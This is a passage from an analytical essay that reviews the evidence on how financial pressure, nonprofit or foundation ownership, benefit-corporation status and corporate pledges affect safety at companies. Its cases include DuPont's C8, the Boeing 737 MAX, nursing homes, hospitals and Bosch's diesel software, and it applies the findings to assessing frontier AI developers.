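*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found nearly the reverse for employees. The study matched 244 listed companies that funds bought between 1997 and 2007 to injury records from 13,452 workplaces, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0%, depending on the comparison. Inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries. Here too the funds chose their targets, and they may have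 picked companies whose slack management any competent new owner would have improved.

The studies differ in who gets hurt and whether the company loses money as a result. An injured worker costs the employer money in downtime, insurance and fines, and workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs or leave. The funds seem to have gained from preventing injuries, since the companies where injuries fell most were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. The government provides 75% of an average nursing home's revenue. Patients are frail, often can't judge the care and tend to go to the nearest home. Earlier research found that they respond weakly or not at all to published quality ratings. A home that cuts staff therefore saves on wages and loses few patients. The decline in quality came from homes that got an above-median share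 of their revenue from Medicare.

The harm is also much harder to see. A manager knows when a worker has lost a finger, but elderly patients often die even in well-run homes, so no family could tell that thin staffing had caused a particular death. Finding the pattern took millions of records.

A buyout also replaces one kind of pressure with another, because a listed company that a fund buys no longer has a quarterly forecast to meet. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell more after buyouts of companies with many analysts following them and many short-term shareholders. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2022) studied the opposite change, from private to listed ownership, and found that safety in American coal mines got worse. This happened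 mainly in the mines where productivity rose most, and especially where the previous owner had strong ties to the community. All of these owners wanted profit, but they had different time horizons and bore the consequences of different harms, so knowing that a company seeks profit doesn't predict much about its safety.

Injuries fell less after buyouts that left a company with more debt, and the decline in nursing-home care likewise came mostly from homes with larger liabilities.

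### Nuclear reactors and the cost of a shutdown

Nuclear power is a good test of whether stronger profit incentives necessarily make a dangerous business more dangerous. When many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, mostly around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Regulated utilities had charged prices that covered their approved costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved, and critics worried that they would spend too little on safety.

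Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at reactors that stayed with utilities, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation doses and serious enforcement actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Safety improved on these measures after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. Fires and enforcement actions are rare, so the estimates for them are imprecise. The sold reactors also weren't a random sample, although states' decisions to open their electricity markets probably had little to do with safety trends at particular reactors.

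A likely explanation is that an idle reactor is extremely expensive. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 of revenue each day it is shut down, while most of its costs continue. Many faults that threaten safety also stop production, so an owner who wants to sell electricity every day has a reason to prevent them. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, so it lost less from a shutdown.

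Regulation also gives owners a financial reason to fix faults. The commission stations inspectors at every plant and can keep a reactor closed, so an owner who neglects a known fault risks months without income. An AI developer that releases a model with a dangerous capability does not normally lose revenue from it immediately, unless customers notice or a government steps in.

The cost of a shutdown can also tempt an owner to put off an inspection. The commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down and check for cracks by the end of 2001, but the operator persuaded it to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost its owner far more than an earlier shutdown would have. Hausman's measures would miss most of this risk, because they count a plant's ordinary faults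 and cannot show whether the chance of a meltdown changed.

### Whether polluting paid for DuPont

For decades the chemical company DuPont used C8, also known as PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and the chemical got into the drinking water of nearby towns. An independent panel of scientists later found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,550 lawsuits.

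Shapira and Zingales argue in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017) that DuPont's pollution probably wasn't a mistake, at least for its shareholders. Using internal documents that came out in the trials, they reject the explanations that DuPont didn't know about the danger, that it was unlucky, or that its managers were acting against the owners' interests. The total bill was around a billion dollars, but it came more than thirty years after 1984, when DuPont had considered ways to reduce the emissions.

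The reasoning works as follows. Say that prevention costs C today. If the company pollutes instead, there is a probability p that someone finds out, in which case it pays L after T years. Money due later counts for less, because the company can invest it in the meantime at a yearly return r. Polluting is cheaper for the shareholders when

C > p × L ÷ (1 + r)^T.

At a return of 7% a year, a bill of $1 billion that arrives after 33 years is equivalent to about $107 million at the start. If prevention would have cost $20 million, the company breaks even when p is 20 ÷ 107, or about 19% (the return and the prevention cost are round numbers for illustration). A manager who thought the chance of being caught was one in ten would have served the shareholders by polluting.

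| Delay before the company pays | Yearly return | Value of the $1 billion bill at the start | Polluting pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | $713 million | 3% |
| 33 years | 7% | $107 million | 19% |
| 33 years | 3% | $377 million | 5% |

This result depends mostly on how long it takes before the company has to pay. A company that expects to pay within five years should take the precaution even if the chance of being caught is only one in thirty. If payment comes after 33 years, the managers who made the decision will have retired long before then, so their own break-even point is probably higher than the shareholders'.

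Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution's damage to people's health was larger than the cost of preventing it, which makes this a real case of the clean-or-dirty choice in Hart and Zingales's model. Lawsuits, regulators and the company's reputation should each have deterred DuPont. Shapira and Zingales conclude that all three failed partly because the company controlled most of the information about C8 and decided when to release it.

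A calculation made after the fact doesn't show what DuPont's managers calculated at the time, and they may never have estimated the chance of being caught. Like the Pinto, DuPont is also a single notorious case, so it can't show how often companies behave this way. But Shapira and Zingales's argument doesn't depend on unusually wicked managers, so it should hold for other harms that are slow and hard to trace. It would also cover misconduct that is never discovered, where the chance of being caught turns out to be zero.

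### The Boeing 737 MAX

A company can be careless about safety even when a failure is sure to be noticed quickly, although the DuPont calculation suggests it will be careful in that situation. Boeing was not careful enough, even though an airliner crash is noticed immediately.

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put new engines on its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised one of them, Southwest, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training, according to a 2020 US House committee report. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much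 of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

A faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and 189 people died. Boeing worked on a fix while the planes kept flying. In March 2019 another faulty reading set off the software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 more people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. By January 2020 Boeing put its own losses at more than $18 billion. Using a second sensor from the start would have cost a tiny fraction of that, even including the simulator training.

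So a manager who cared only about long-run profit should have been more careful. But the lost orders were certain and immediate, while Boeing's engineers had underestimated the risk of a crash, partly because they assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within seconds. The threat of a huge loss deters only people who believe it could happen. Suffering such a loss doesn't seem to have fixed Boeing's safety problems either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the plane had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

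### When pressure worsens safety

The table sets out the conditions in each case and what happened to safety.

| Condition | Effect on safety | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company has more debt or less cash | Worsened: 5.6% more injuries for one standard deviation of debt | Cohn and Wardlaw |
| Lenders gain power after a broken covenant | Worsened | *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* |
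| Profit only just meets the forecast | Worsened: 5% to 15% more injuries | Caskey and Ozel |
| The price of a mine's output jumps | Worsened, though extra cash alone helped | Charles and colleagues |
| A listed company takes over a privately held coal mine | Worsened | Gilje and Wittry |
| Profit falls at a small or midsize airline | Worsened | Rose |
| Profit falls at one of the largest airlines | No clear change in accidents | Rose |
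| A fund buys a nursing home, where patients can't easily judge care and the government pays | Worsened: 11% more deaths | Gupta and colleagues |
| A fund buys a listed company, where the employer bears much of the cost of injuries | Improved: 11% to 15% fewer injuries | Cohn and colleagues |
| A reactor goes to an owner who loses revenue in every shutdown, under close inspection | Improved | Hausman |
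| Harm reaches outsiders decades later and the company controls the information | Worsened | Shapira and Zingales on DuPont |
| A rival is taking orders and the regulator relies on the company's own checks | Worsened | Boeing 737 MAX |

Safety got worse in nine of the twelve rows, but that 75% is not a base rate, because the rows are not a representative sample. DuPont and Boeing are in the table because they went wrong. The other rows reflect what economists chose to study and had data for, and several describe the same kind of company under slightly different pressure.

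We also can't tell from the effect sizes in these studies what share of ordinary companies would give up profit for safety, because the effect sizes are averages. Suppose injuries rise by 10% on average when companies come under financial pressure. Every company might have become 10% more dangerous, or one in ten might have let its injuries double while the other nine changed nothing. The share of companies that kept injuries from rising would be zero in the first case and 90% in the second.

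Where researchers could measure the change, ordinary financial pressure typically made common, recorded harms about 5% to 15% more frequent. Companies kept most of their precautions. But regulators count these harms, and when workers are injured or planes crash, the company itself pays for much of the damage. The effect of pressure could be much larger for a danger that resembles C8 more than a workplace injury, but we have no comparable measurements of how much larger. Any starting probability that an ordinary company will make a costly safety choice therefore has to be set by judgement, and it should be lower the longer the harm takes to appear and the less outsiders can see.

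## Whether nonprofit or foundation ownership changes behaviour

If owners are more likely to neglect what outsiders can't see, people who pay for services they can't fully check have reason to prefer an owner who gains nothing by skimping. A donor who pays for famine relief abroad, for example, can't check whether the food arrived. A woman who pays for her father's nursing home sees the lobby and the menu, but not how often the night staff turn him in bed.

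The legal scholar Henry Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for cases where a buyer can't tell whether she got what she paid for, so a contract does little to protect her. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* explains his theory. Hansmann applied it to the law in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981). He argued that a nonprofit may make as much profit as it likes but can't pay any of it out to the people who control it, so they have less reason to cut corners that the buyer can't see.

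Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) used this idea to explain why an entrepreneur would start a nonprofit at all. Suppose the head of a nursing home can save $100,000 a year by cutting night staff, and no family will notice. Her conscience and the risk of exposure bother her as much as losing $60,000 would. If she owns the home, she keeps the $100,000 and makes the cut. If the home is a nonprofit, she can only spend the savings inside it, on a nicer office or a pleasant conference, and to her those are worth perhaps 40 cents on the dollar. She would gain $40,000 worth of comforts, which isn't enough, so the night staff stay. In general she cuts when

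d × S > c,

where S is the saving, c is what the cut costs her personally, and d is how much of each saved dollar she can enjoy. For an owner d is 1, and for the head of a nonprofit it is lower.

Even a selfish founder might choose nonprofit status, because donors, customers and staff will offer better terms to someone who has less to gain by cheating them. The choice is therefore weak evidence that a founder has good intentions. Nonprofit status matters mainly because it changes what the founder can gain later.

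### Where the theory is weak

Contract failure theory predicts that nonprofits will do better where customers can't judge quality, and about the same where they can. Legal scholars have disputed this prediction. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that the theory fits donors well but customers badly, because a donor gets nothing back that she could inspect, while a patient at least experiences the care.

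*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and that it is a mistake to compare what their managers gain from cheating. The inequality above suggests why that comparison could mislead. A nonprofit's manager may gain less from cheating (a lower d), but if she owns no shares and has a secure salary, she may also lose less if exposed (a lower c). She could then be as tempted as the owner of a for-profit firm.

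The theory has a bigger gap when applied to AI. Contract failure concerns buyers, and most of the people a dangerous model might kill are not buyers. An organisation with a cause can also want money as much as one with shareholders does. A nonprofit hospital that saves money by disposing of its waste carelessly, for example, can spend the savings on its patients, and its managers may feel justified in doing so.

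Government-owned facilities have no shareholders either, but Konisky and Teodoro found in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) that they broke US clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private ones did. Regulators were also less likely to penalise the government-owned facilities.

### Comparing nonprofit and for-profit care

Health care has the most data on ownership, because thousands of nonprofit and for-profit providers do the same work. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 studies, every statistically significant comparison favoured the nonprofits, and in three, every one favoured the for-profits. The rest had mixed results.

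Results could be combined for four measures. Nonprofit nursing homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when nobody moves a bedridden person. Nonprofits also seemed to tie residents down less and to have fewer faults in official inspections, but chance could explain both differences. According to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, the estimates imply about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every American nursing home.

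Some of this gap may be due to price. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used the official audits of all 10,168 German homes. The for-profit homes scored lower in five of six quality categories, but they also charged about 10% less.

*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* reports that in Australia, residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in cities and a 17% higher risk in the regions just outside them. Yet they had no more emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays. Frailer residents could explain the deaths, but they should also have needed hospital care more often. Both findings would fit if for-profit homes called ambulances too rarely, though there may be more ordinary explanations.

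The average difference in death rates between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals is small. An earlier review by several of the researchers who worked on the nursing-home review combined 14 studies of adult patients in American hospitals, with data from 1982 to 1995. The risk of death was 2% higher in for-profit hospitals, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.8%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients die in a nonprofit hospital, about 102 would die in a for-profit one. Six of the studies found a significant advantage for nonprofits and one found the opposite. Two studies also adjusted for staffing, which shrank the gap from 6% to 4% in one and from 3% to 1% in the other, so thin staffing could be part of the cause.

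*Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014) surveyed nine reviews of this kind. According to *Comparing public and private providers*, it found higher death rates in for-profit than in nonprofit care, but no clear difference between for-profit and public providers. The second finding is hard to explain with Hansmann's theory, because nobody takes profits out of a public hospital either.

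Recent data show a much larger gap. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026) compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten US states. They used 1.17 million Medicare admissions from 2024, all for common operations or for one of five serious conditions, such as pneumonia and stroke. After adjustment for illness and type of hospital, the 30-day death rate at for-profit hospitals was 0.48 percentage points higher among surgical patients and 1.13 points higher among the others. These are large differences, since about 9% of all the patients died within 30 days.

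McHugh and colleagues attribute 40% to 45% of the extra deaths to nurse staffing. In the for-profit hospitals, 71% of nurses said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% in the nonprofits. The for-profits could probably have afforded more nurses, since their average operating margin was 6.9%, compared with −1.8% for the nonprofits.

These figures come from a single year, so they can't show what happens when ownership changes. The staffing measure also relies on nurses' own opinions, and unhappy nurses may judge their workload more harshly. When McHugh and colleagues used the government's risk-adjusted death rates instead, the gap was only 0.23 points.

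*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports more mixed results for heart attacks. In for-profit hospitals, a slightly smaller share of patients died during their first stay (6.26%, against 6.53%), but a larger share were readmitted within 30 days. This is roughly what we would expect from Hansmann's theory, because a relapse at home two weeks later is less noticeable than a death on the ward and harder to blame on the hospital.

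Differences between patients can also produce a gap that has nothing to do with ownership. Patients at nonprofit dialysis clinics initially seemed to have 5% fewer hospital admissions than those at for-profit clinics. The difference disappeared in *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* after adjustments that included whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis, which clinics don't control.

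### Hospitals that changed owners

Hospitals that convert from nonprofit to for-profit allow a stronger test, because researchers can compare the same hospital before and after the change. The hospital stays in the same town, so the result can't be due to for-profit companies opening hospitals in particular kinds of places. Researchers can also check whether care was already getting worse before the sale.

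Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, followed elderly American patients from 1984 to 1995. Their data included 133 hospitals that became for-profit and 81 that stopped being for-profit. They expected new owners to save on things that patients and their doctors don't see, such as tests and discharge planning, but not to make cuts that would cause deaths in the hospital.

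Picone and colleagues found that one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, its patients' risk of dying within a year of admission was 9 percentage points higher than five or more years before the conversion. Deaths within 30 days rose less, and that rise could be due to chance. Wage spending fell sharply in the year of conversion and partly recovered later, and the death rate then returned to its old level. The researchers suggest that the new managers cut too far, saw the results and reversed some of the cuts.

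The upheaval that comes with any change of ownership is a poor explanation on its own for the extra deaths, because deaths did not rise at the hospitals that left for-profit ownership. The small sample is a bigger weakness. Only about 200 admissions fall in the crucial period one to two years after conversion, and the 95% interval for the 9-point estimate runs from about 2 to 17. In a national set of discharge records, in-hospital deaths did not change after such conversions, though pneumonia complications became more common.

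In a later and far bigger study, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha matched 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that didn't, and the converting hospitals treated 1.8 million of the patients studied (Healio, 2014). Margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. Death rates, quality of care and nurse staffing did not change differently in the two groups. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds* quotes the researchers as also finding no evidence that new money improves care, as companies that buy hospitals often promise. Jha concluded that anyone who wants better hospital care should treat the choice between nonprofit and for-profit as "a distraction" (Harvard Gazette, *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

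The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that most earlier data on conversions came from the 1990s and generally suggested higher death rates. Conditions may have changed since then, as Medicare began publishing hospital quality scores in the mid-2000s, which made new owners less able to hide poor quality. The older samples may also have been too small to trust.

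The stronger test shrinks the difference, and the best recent study found no detectable difference, though it might have missed an effect as small as 2%. Conversions could also understate what nonprofit ownership does at its best, because many hospitals that convert are already in financial trouble and may have made their cuts before the sale. I read the evidence much as Jha does for hospitals, though a little less dismissively. Nonprofit status probably prevents some harm, but not much, and mainly where staffing is thin and nobody is checking.

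### Industrial foundations

Large commercial companies rarely belong to charities, but in Denmark and Germany many belong to industrial foundations. The brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk are Danish examples. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Thomsen and Caspar Rose, found that listed companies under foundation control did about as well for their investors as other listed companies.

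These studies measure how long companies last, how much financial risk they take and what they earn, but not how safe they are. A company can last a long time and still poison its neighbours. DuPont was 182 years old in 1984, when it considered cutting its C8 emissions but did not. Foundation-owned companies may also last longer partly because founders tend to leave a foundation a company that is already thriving.

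Thomsen's paper with Christa Børsting, *Foundation ownership, reputation, and labour* (2017), is probably his closest work to safety. They found that foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid their staff more and kept them longer. This is mildly encouraging, because experienced workers tend to have fewer accidents.

Low debt is another reason to think foundation-owned companies may have fewer injuries. If such a company's debt were lower by 10% of assets, Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate would imply roughly 2.5% fewer injuries. But that is an extrapolation from American companies with ordinary owners, and it doesn't cover harm to people outside the company.

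### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

Fried and Reiter argue that the best-known foundation-controlled companies are poor evidence about conflicts between mission and profit, because these companies have hardly any such conflicts. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to pay for medical research, hospitals and other good causes. Its control of the board provides stability by preventing a hostile bid. Its funding of good causes depends on the company paying out money for decades to come, which the company's other investors also want.

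The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that it cares about commercial results. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and its share price fell by more than half, the foundation backed the removal of the chief executive and then of much of the board.

Foundation control has not kept Novo Nordisk out of trouble over safety either. The US drug regulator required the company to warn doctors that its diabetes drug Victoza might cause a rare thyroid cancer. The Justice Department alleged that sales staff played the warning down, and in 2017 the company paid about $58 million to settle, with no finding of liability. Investor-owned drug makers have settled many similar cases, so in this respect Novo Nordisk looks much like its peers.

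A charitable trust that supports a school in Pennsylvania holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker. Fried and Reiter explain that the trustees' only duty is to keep the school funded, and that they would breach it by choosing directors who put other aims ahead of profit. The trust's charitable purpose therefore gives it no reason to spend money on anyone else, including the children who harvest cocoa in West Africa, to whom the trustees have no legal duty. In 2001 Hershey and other chocolate makers promised to end the worst forms of child labour in their cocoa supply by 2005, but the industry missed that deadline and several later ones.

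### Bosch and the diesel scandal

Bosch, the German engineering group, is a better test because it has no outside investors. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but does not control the company. A separate industrial trust holds about 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the rest.

Bosch supplied the engine controls for many of the diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests. The software detected official tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Chossière and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the excess from Volkswagen-group cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe, among strangers who could not have known which car or supplier had harmed them.

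German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 for negligent supervision. They found that since 2008 it had delivered about 17 million control units, some with illegal software, though they said the initiative had come from the carmakers. Bosch had already agreed to pay $327.5 million to American car owners and dealers, without admitting liability. German newspapers reported in 2015 that Bosch had warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using the software on the road would be illegal. If so, someone at Bosch saw the danger and the company still kept Volkswagen as a customer, which scores 0 on the 0-to-4 rule for scoring decisions.

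Foundation ownership didn't prevent the harm, but it's hard to tell from one company whether it made the harm less likely. ZF, another German supplier, belongs mostly to a foundation that the city of Friedrichshafen runs, and it paid €42.5 million in 2020 over its part in the diesel affair. Continental, which is publicly listed, paid €100 million in 2024. Two foundation-owned suppliers and one listed supplier therefore failed in much the same way. A proper comparison would also include the suppliers that turned such work down, but nobody has a list of them.

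Bosch had no shareholders demanding a higher dividend, but it still faced commercial pressure because large customers could take their orders elsewhere, and jobs in some divisions depended on those orders.

### Patagonia and Mozilla

Patagonia, the American outdoor-clothing company, has made choices that look expensive, such as switching all its cotton to organic in 1996, long before most customers asked for it. But its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family owned the company until 2022, when they gave the voting shares to a trust and the rest to a nonprofit. Fried and Reiter note that the family still guides the company, the trust and the nonprofit. Patagonia's record is therefore evidence about a founder with firm views and no outside investors, and we can't yet tell from it what the trust will do without him.

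Even Patagonia was slow to stop using harmful chemicals when its products depended on them. Its rain jackets relied on fluorinated coatings, from the same chemical family as DuPont's C8, and the company didn't finish removing them until 2025.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, belongs to a nonprofit foundation that promotes an open internet. In 2019 Firefox began to block many advertising trackers by default, which favoured its users even though nearly all of Mozilla's income came, directly or indirectly, from advertising. Mozilla's finance chief testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of its revenue, and that about 85% of that came from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Mozilla has no investors to overrule it, but it risks losing most of its revenue if it offends Google. Early in 2025 Mozilla also removed from its website a promise never to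 sell users' data. It said that legal definitions of "sale" had become too broad for the promise, but many users didn't believe this explanation.

### Features a frontier AI developer lacks

Most foundation-owned companies grow out of their own profits. Novo Nordisk sold insulin for decades before it needed a large new factory for another product, and Bosch has never had to sell shares to the public. A frontier AI developer can't wait decades for profits to fund its growth. Under Anthropic's 2023 governance rules, one stage was due to begin in May 2027 or once the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion in a single round, according to Fried and Reiter, and investors who supply that much money can refuse to fund the next one.

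Shares also weaken the mechanism in Hansmann's theory, which keeps d low by preventing the people in charge from enjoying the savings. If an AI developer pays its executives and engineers in shares, d rises again for the people who decide whether to delay a release, regardless of who controls the company. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, for example, holds only about a quarter of the operating company, while investors and staff own the rest.

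The markets differ too. After a six-month delay to fix a safety problem, people with diabetes will still need insulin and a brewer will still have a beer to sell, but an AI developer's model may be out of date. A foundation's patience helps most where a company loses little business by waiting, so the Danish evidence on long-term ownership probably overstates what the same structure would do for an AI company.

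Regulation may be one reason why ownership makes so little difference to hospital deaths. Whoever owns them, hospitals need licences and face inspections, and drug makers must prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. A frontier model normally faces nothing comparable before release. Ownership might therefore matter more in AI than in health care, for better or worse, because fewer rules limit what the owner can do. Bosch is a reason not to assume the effect would be good, since it had a patient owner and a regulator that checked only what happened during the test.

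Nonprofit or foundation ownership should only slightly raise the estimated chance that a new AI developer will put safety first. The estimate should rise more if the company can also fund its own growth and the people who decide on releases hold no shares in it. Few frontier developers are likely to meet either condition.

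## What benefit-corporation status, pledges and industry codes add

Few founders give their company to a foundation, because doing so means giving up a fortune. Three other safeguards cost them much less. They can make the company a public benefit corporation with a few lines in its charter, sign a pledge in a minute, or join an industry code for a membership fee and some paperwork. A new AI developer will probably have at least one of the three, since the two best-known developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations.

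### What Delaware law requires

A public benefit corporation must name at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on almost any group or interest other than the shareholders. A company could name "advancing the science of AI" as its benefit without mentioning safety, although its directors would still have to consider the people a dangerous model might hurt.

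The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Suppose they learn that a new model might help someone build a weapon, and that fixing this would cost $500 million. If they read the engineers' report, discuss it and delay the release, they have done their duty, but they have probably also done it if they read the report and release the model because they think its medical uses outweigh the risk. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies this duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest.

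Directors of ordinary companies already have much of the freedom to spend on safety that directors of a public benefit corporation have. Delaware courts expect them to serve shareholders, but rarely second-guess a board that claims a precaution will pay off in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also approve a precaution while admitting that it won't pay off.

Benefit-corporation status matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors would therefore have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's board could have taken that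 concern into account. That discretion is a defence against the takeovers in Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift, but only if the board wants to use it.

Someone injured by an unsafe model can't sue the directors for failing to balance these interests, because the directors owe that person no duty under this part of the law. The injured person would need to bring an ordinary injury claim against the company. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Shareholders of a private company worth $50 billion would therefore need a $1 billion stake to sue. If the same company were listed, members of a campaign group could pool their money to buy enough shares.

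At least every two years, the board must tell shareholders what it has done for the public benefit and for the people the company affects. The board chooses its own objectives and the standards for measuring them. The law doesn't require an outside audit or a public report, though a company can write either into its charter or bylaws. US legislatures do not seem to be urgently trying to tighten such rules. NYU Law's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) found only three bills on social-enterprise forms in 2025 and described the legislation as having plateaued.

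Delaware has made it easier for companies to give up benefit-corporation status. It originally required approval from two-thirds of the shares. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required, but the 2020 edition did not. The general rule for charter amendments now applies, so the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Under the old rule, investors with just over a third of the votes could block an exit, and now they need half. A founder who holds most of the votes and picks the directors can drop the status at will unless the company's charter sets a stricter requirement, so an assessor should check the charter for one.

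### How benefit corporations behave

Most other states with benefit corporations have stricter reporting rules than Delaware. They generally require an annual report on the company's website that measures its performance against a third-party standard. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, checked whether companies followed these rules. In July 2014, he searched the website of every benefit corporation formed in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia by the end of 2012, and wrote to the company or its agent if there was no website. He contacted them all within a week so that they couldn't warn one another and hurriedly write reports.

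Of 123 companies, 100 were still active, and only 8 of those had a benefit report. Murray had expected between 30 and 60. Excluding 22 companies that had no website and never replied raises the rate to only about 10%.

Many of these companies were probably tiny. One told Murray that it had no revenue yet and was still running a pilot, apparently unaware that it had to report anyway. A frontier AI developer with a legal department would almost certainly file its report. But the survey shows that little happens to companies that ignore the rule. Most states set no specific penalty, and customers cannot sue over a missing report. The survey would be hard to repeat in Delaware, where companies may send their reports only to shareholders.

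In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied early investments in public benefit corporations and found that ordinary venture capital funds were backing them. The status therefore doesn't seem to deter investors, which should reassure founders who worry about raising money. But the finding also suggests that investors don't expect the status to make a company give up profit, because funds that have to earn a return for their own investors would then presumably stay away or pay less.

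The claim that benefit-corporation status makes a company safer rests on legal theory alone, because nobody appears to have compared injuries, pollution or legal violations at benefit corporations with those at similar ordinary companies. The comparison would be hard to make in any dangerous industry. ABC News' examples of listed public benefit corporations are the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, none of which is likely to kill many members of the public by neglecting safety.

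### Etsy and xAI

"Benefit corporation" is a legal status that a state grants to any company that files the right documents. People often confuse it with "B Corp", a certification from B Lab, a private nonprofit that scores companies on their treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment. In 2015 B Lab charged between $500 and more than $50,000 a year for certification, depending on the company's revenue. A company can have either one without the other, although B Lab has required many certified companies to adopt the legal status.

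Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, got its B Corp certificate in 2012 and listed its shares in 2015. It had to become a public benefit corporation to keep the certificate, and late in 2017 it announced that it would not. Josh Silverman, who had become chief executive that May while investors were pressing for better results, said the conversion was complicated and untested for a company already on the stock market. It was untested, since Veeva became the first listed company to convert only in 2021. But Etsy had also just been through a fight with investors about costs, which gave its board an obvious reason not to take on a new duty to people other than shareholders. Etsy never had benefit-corporation status, although it is sometimes cited as a company that abandoned it.

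xAI, Musk's AI company, did abandon it. The company registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in March 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that it had given up the status by May 2024. xAI does not seem to have announced the change or explained it. The status had lasted about 14 months, and it took another 15 for the news to come out. We can't tell from this whether xAI became less careful. It does show that a founder can drop the status without paying any visible price, and that an assessor should check the state's register rather than rely on an old press release.

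### The Business Roundtable's pledge

Pledges take even less effort, because they don't require a filing. In August 2019 the heads of 181 large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, their lobby group, on the purpose of a corporation. The group had held since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The new statement promised to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that hardly any of the chief executives asked their boards for approval before signing, which suggests that the executives didn't expect to change much.

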